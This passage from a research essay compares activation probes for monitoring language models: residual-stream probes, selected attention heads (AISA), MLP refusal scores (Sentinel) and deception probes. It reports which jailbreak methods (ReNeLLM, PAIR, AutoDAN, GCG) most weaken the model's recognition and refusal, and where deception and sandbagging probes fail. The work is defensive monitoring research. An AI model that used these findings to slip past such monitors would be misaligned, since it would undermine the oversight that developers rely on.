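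Some evidence supports this. Attribution graphs show MLP features that combine simpler ones. In the weight-copying experiment, MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights did. But attention heads can also make nonlinear comparisons, as they seem to when Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a banana is red. A monitor that ignored attention would miss such a comparison unless an MLP later responded to it.

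An alarm for harmfulness would have to read something from the MLPs other than refusal writing, because refusal writing is low when the model is about to comply with a harmful request, just as it is for a harmless request. It is strongest when the model is about to refuse, which is when a monitor is least needed.

A more speculative idea is that safety-relevant computation lies in the rare cases where an MLP is strongly nonlinear. Balogh found that a linear surrogate is good enough at most positions and does most of its damage at a few. A monitor could therefore measure the gap

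‖MLP(x) − (Wx + b)‖

at every position and look more closely wherever it is large. This idea is untested. Balogh measured how well models predict ordinary text, not how they handle harmful requests, and an unusual name might produce as large a gap as a plan to deceive someone. A first test would be to check whether the gap separates harmful requests from matched harmless ones, and whether it adds anything to an ordinary probe.

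### When the residual stream is enough

Both arguments meet the same reply: the residual stream contains what movers and transforming components write. If a probe scores the vector xₗ with a set of weights w, its score splits into one term per update, as a logit does in direct logit attribution:

w·xₗ = w·x₀ + Σₖ w·Δₖ

Here k runs over all attention and MLP layers up to that point. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes in live systems, calls the residual stream the standard place for probes.

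The formula also shows that the residual-stream probe is limited to using the same weights w for every update. A probe that read attention and MLP updates separately could weight them differently. With unlimited training data, it could never do worse than the residual-stream probe, because it could reproduce that probe by using the same weights for every update.

Whether a probe reads a head's output or the residual stream matters when other components obscure the head's signal. Suppose that along some direction, a head's output is higher by 1 on average for harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the values follow normal distributions, a probe reading the head's output along that direction has an AUC of 0.92. Now suppose other components write unrelated information along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 1. In the residual stream, the total standard deviation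 is √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12, and the AUC falls to 0.74. A better direction may exist, but finding it in 4,096 dimensions is hard with few examples.

This may be what happened in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which compared probes on requests about dangerous chemistry in three models. Probes on attention and MLP activations scored 7% to 12% higher than probes on the residual stream, which often came last. Scores were in log-space AUC, which usually means AUC weighted toward low false-alarm rates. The result is good evidence against assuming that the residual stream is always enough, but it doesn't favor components that move information over those that transform it, since probes on both did well.

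Reading an earlier component can also give earlier warning, but the gain is small when both components act before the reply. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, Weng and colleagues took their attention score from layers 18 to 21 and their MLP score from layers 21 to 23, so both scores are ready before the model writes its first word. The gain is larger in models that reason first, because harmfulness stays readable throughout the reasoning, while components write a strong refusal signal only when the answer begins. A monitor for harmfulness could therefore stop such a model in the middle of its reasoning. It might also be able to do this by reading the residual stream, so the timing depends more on which property the monitor detects than on which component it reads.

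Separate readings are most useful for explaining a failure. Weng and colleagues compared several methods for getting models to answer harmful requests. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside an innocent-looking task, produced the lowest recognition scores and the highest rate of harmful answers. Recognition was higher with PAIR and AutoDAN, which rewrite prompts automatically, but refusal writing was still weak. GCG, which adds a computed string of text to the request, hardly reduced refusal writing and succeeded less often.

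A developer might respond to the ReNeLLM failures by training the model to recognize disguised requests, and to the PAIR failures by strengthening the link from recognition to refusal. But these results are averages over groups of prompts in three models, and the scores for a single prompt could be much less clear. Zhao and colleagues found different directions for harmfulness and refusal, so two probes on the residual stream could in principle distinguish the two kinds of failure without reading separate components.

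### AISA's selected attention heads

AISA provides the best evidence for reading attention. Song and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the AEGIS-2 dataset. They placed the probes at 15 points in each layer of an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, covering attention, MLPs and the residual stream. Probes at the majority of these points did at least as well as the specialized safety classifiers in the original AEGIS-2 evaluation, which had accuracies below 82%. A monitor can therefore detect harmful prompts from almost anywhere in this model.

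Of the 15 places tested, head outputs gave the lowest accuracy when averaged over all heads and the highest when taken from the best heads. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in other versions of the model, including one with extra safety training, and when they trained the probes on different data.

AISA therefore ranks all 1,024 heads by their probes' accuracy on a validation set and keeps the top 16. Its danger score is the average of their predictions:

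q = (1/16) Σₕ sigmoid(wₕ·aₕ + bₕ)

Here aₕ is the output of head h at the last position of the prompt, wₕ and bₕ are its probe's weights and offset, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. The 16 probes have 2,064 trained parameters in total, about half as many as one probe on the residual stream would have. As more heads were added, accuracy soon leveled off in the ordinary chat models and fell in the uncensored ones.

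With Llama 3.1 8B, AISA averaged 91.9% accuracy over 13 test sets, compared with 92.0% for GPT-5 mini acting as a separate detector. On AEGIS-2, which wasn't part of AISA's training data for this comparison, it scored 72% against GPT-5 mini's 80%. Song and colleagues attribute about half of AISA's success to their training set of roughly 8,000 prompts, so the choice of heads explains only part of it.

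Picking the best of many heads by their test scores can overstate its accuracy. Suppose each of the 1,024 heads had a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tested them all on 1,445 prompts, the size of AEGIS-2's validation set. The best head could score about 83% by luck alone. Song and colleagues keep this luck out of AISA's final results by choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on others. Anyone who compares the best head with a single residual-stream vector needs to do the same.

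AISA reads a formatting token at the end of the prompt, where all information about the request has to arrive through attention, so its result fits the argument for watching movers. In the examples Song and colleagues examined, the heads' predictions shifted as the model processed the prompt, but on harmful prompts they converged at the final formatting tokens. That makes those tokens a good place to take a single reading. As with Weng and colleagues' probes, though, MLPs may have detected the harm earlier, at the words of the request.

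### What Sentinel's error rates measure

Results from Sentinel, the monitor that Weng and colleagues built, slightly favor MLPs. Sentinel reads its scores at the end of the prompt, and a classifier then chooses whether to leave the request unchanged or add a reminder to be safe, to be helpful, or both. The table gives the percentage of wrong outcomes, averaged over eight models with 7 billion to 31 billion parameters.

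| What the monitor does | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | Refusals of ordinary requests | Refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adds a reminder | 96.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 61.6 |
| Always adds the safety reminder | 30.5 | 2.9 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| Reads the attention score | 39.9 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 38.1 |
| Reads the MLP score | 37.2 | 0.3 | 67.5 | 35.0 |
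| Reads both | 35.2 | 0.1 | 55.7 | 30.3 |

The error rates are high partly because Weng and colleagues selected the test requests from each model's past behavior. They used adversarial prompts that had already produced a harmful answer from that model, sensitive-sounding requests it had already refused, and ordinary requests it had answered normally. This is a sensible way to test whether a monitor can correct known failures, but it gives little indication of how often the system would fail in everyday use, where most requests are ordinary.

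The rates also don't measure how often Sentinel misjudges a request, because the right reminder can still fail. A monitor that always identified which of the three groups a request belonged to would add the safety reminder to every adversarial prompt, the helpfulness reminder to every sensitive-sounding request and nothing to ordinary requests. Its average error would still be 30.1%, according to the figures Weng and colleagues report for each reminder. Sentinel comes very close to this with both scores. It can even do better on the sensitive-sounding requests, because it may add different reminders to different requests within that group.

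Part of the advantage of reading both scores could come from having more inputs. Sentinel's classifier receives a separate value for each selected layer, with two to seven attention values and one to twelve MLP values depending on the model. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each set of values averaged into a single number. The error was then 43.0% with attention alone, 41.4% with MLPs alone and 39.3% with both. Reading both still beat each model's better single score in six of the eight models, and the average improvement across all eight was 1.5 percentage points. But at 39.3%, the two-number version was barely better than adding the safety reminder to every request.

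The lower error with the MLP score doesn't necessarily contradict AISA, because the two studies compare different things. AISA trained the same kind of probe at every location, always to detect harmful prompts. Sentinel's attention score also detects harm, but its MLP score measures refusal writing. Choosing a reminder requires estimating whether the model is about to refuse, which the MLP score measures more directly. Sentinel also reads each layer's whole attention update, where a strong signal from a few heads may be harder to find. A fair test of where to read would train the same probes on attention, MLPs and the residual stream, and then use each to choose reminders. Weng and colleagues didn't include a residual-stream version in their comparison.

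### Probes for deception and other behaviors

Detecting harmful requests is different from detecting deception, because a model can lie in answer to a harmless question. Neither AISA nor Sentinel tests for such lies.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 9B. To train a probe, they gave the model a system prompt telling it to be honest or deceptive, followed by a reply such as "The blue whale is the...". They left out the end of each statement so that the probe would have to detect an intention to deceive rather than a false statement. They then tested the probes on ten datasets with more realistic kinds of deception.

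A probe with the standard pair of system prompts had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe found with other prompts reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797, but this is closer to an upper limit than to what a monitor could achieve in use. On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained on prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

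Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes to find out which design choices mattered. In Gemma, the system prompts used in training explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and the layer explained only 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. A deception probe's training data therefore seems to matter far more than which of the tested layers it reads. The Gemma experiment covered only the residual stream at three layers, so it doesn't show whether attention or MLP activations would have worked better.

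There is some evidence that the main obstacle was finding a direction that worked across different kinds of deception, rather than reading from the residual stream. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The probes may have relied partly on peculiarities of each dataset, but a single layer of the residual stream still contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly. Moving the probe to attention heads or MLPs wouldn't necessarily make it work better on other kinds of deception.

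A good result in one model may not carry over to another either. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a probe of this design on Llama 3.3 70B had AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging. Probes of this kind have also raised false alarms on fiction and role-play, where a model says untrue things without deceiving anyone.

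Bajwa and Poesio studied deception, recognition of high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared directions from logistic regression, which fits the best boundary between two groups, with the difference between the groups' averages. They tested each direction first as a detector, then by adding it to the residual stream to see whether the model's behavior changed.

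For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave better detectors, but the difference between averages changed the model's behavior more. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The layer where a direction had the most influence could also come well before the layer where it was easiest to detect. A high AUC therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the direction a probe has found. A monitor can still work if the signal only accompanies the behavior, but it may fail in new situations where the two no longer occur together.

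### Running probes on live requests

One reason to read activations is that it can take little computation. Bajwa and Poesio cite a 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues in which probes for high-stakes situations rivaled language models trained as monitors while using up to a million times less computation. One of the best designs was an "attention probe", named for the probe's own learned weighting of tokens, not for the model's attention layers.

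*Undercurrent* lists features that a live system needs but common research tools don't provide. The system must be able to stop a single request, keep the probe within a fixed time limit, and copy activations out without slowing the model when the monitor falls behind.

The choice of where to read also affects how much data a monitor must copy. At two bytes per number, copying one residual-stream vector of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 kilobytes per token. Copying either all the head outputs or all the MLP updates takes about 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 megabytes for a reply of 1,000 tokens. Copying the outputs of the 16 heads that AISA selects takes only 4 kilobytes per token. Reading attention therefore requires copying little data once someone has worked out which heads to read, but the search has to be repeated for each new model.

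In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers say that a monitor can read a model's actions and activations, and that the company has so far also relied on the model's written reasoning. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, which would make oversight depend more on actions and activations.

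A residual-stream probe at one middle layer is a reasonable baseline for a developer starting now. Selected heads and MLP updates are worth adding if they improve detection on prompts from sources the developer didn't use for training or selection. The results on deception suggest spending at least as much effort on the training examples as on the choice of component.
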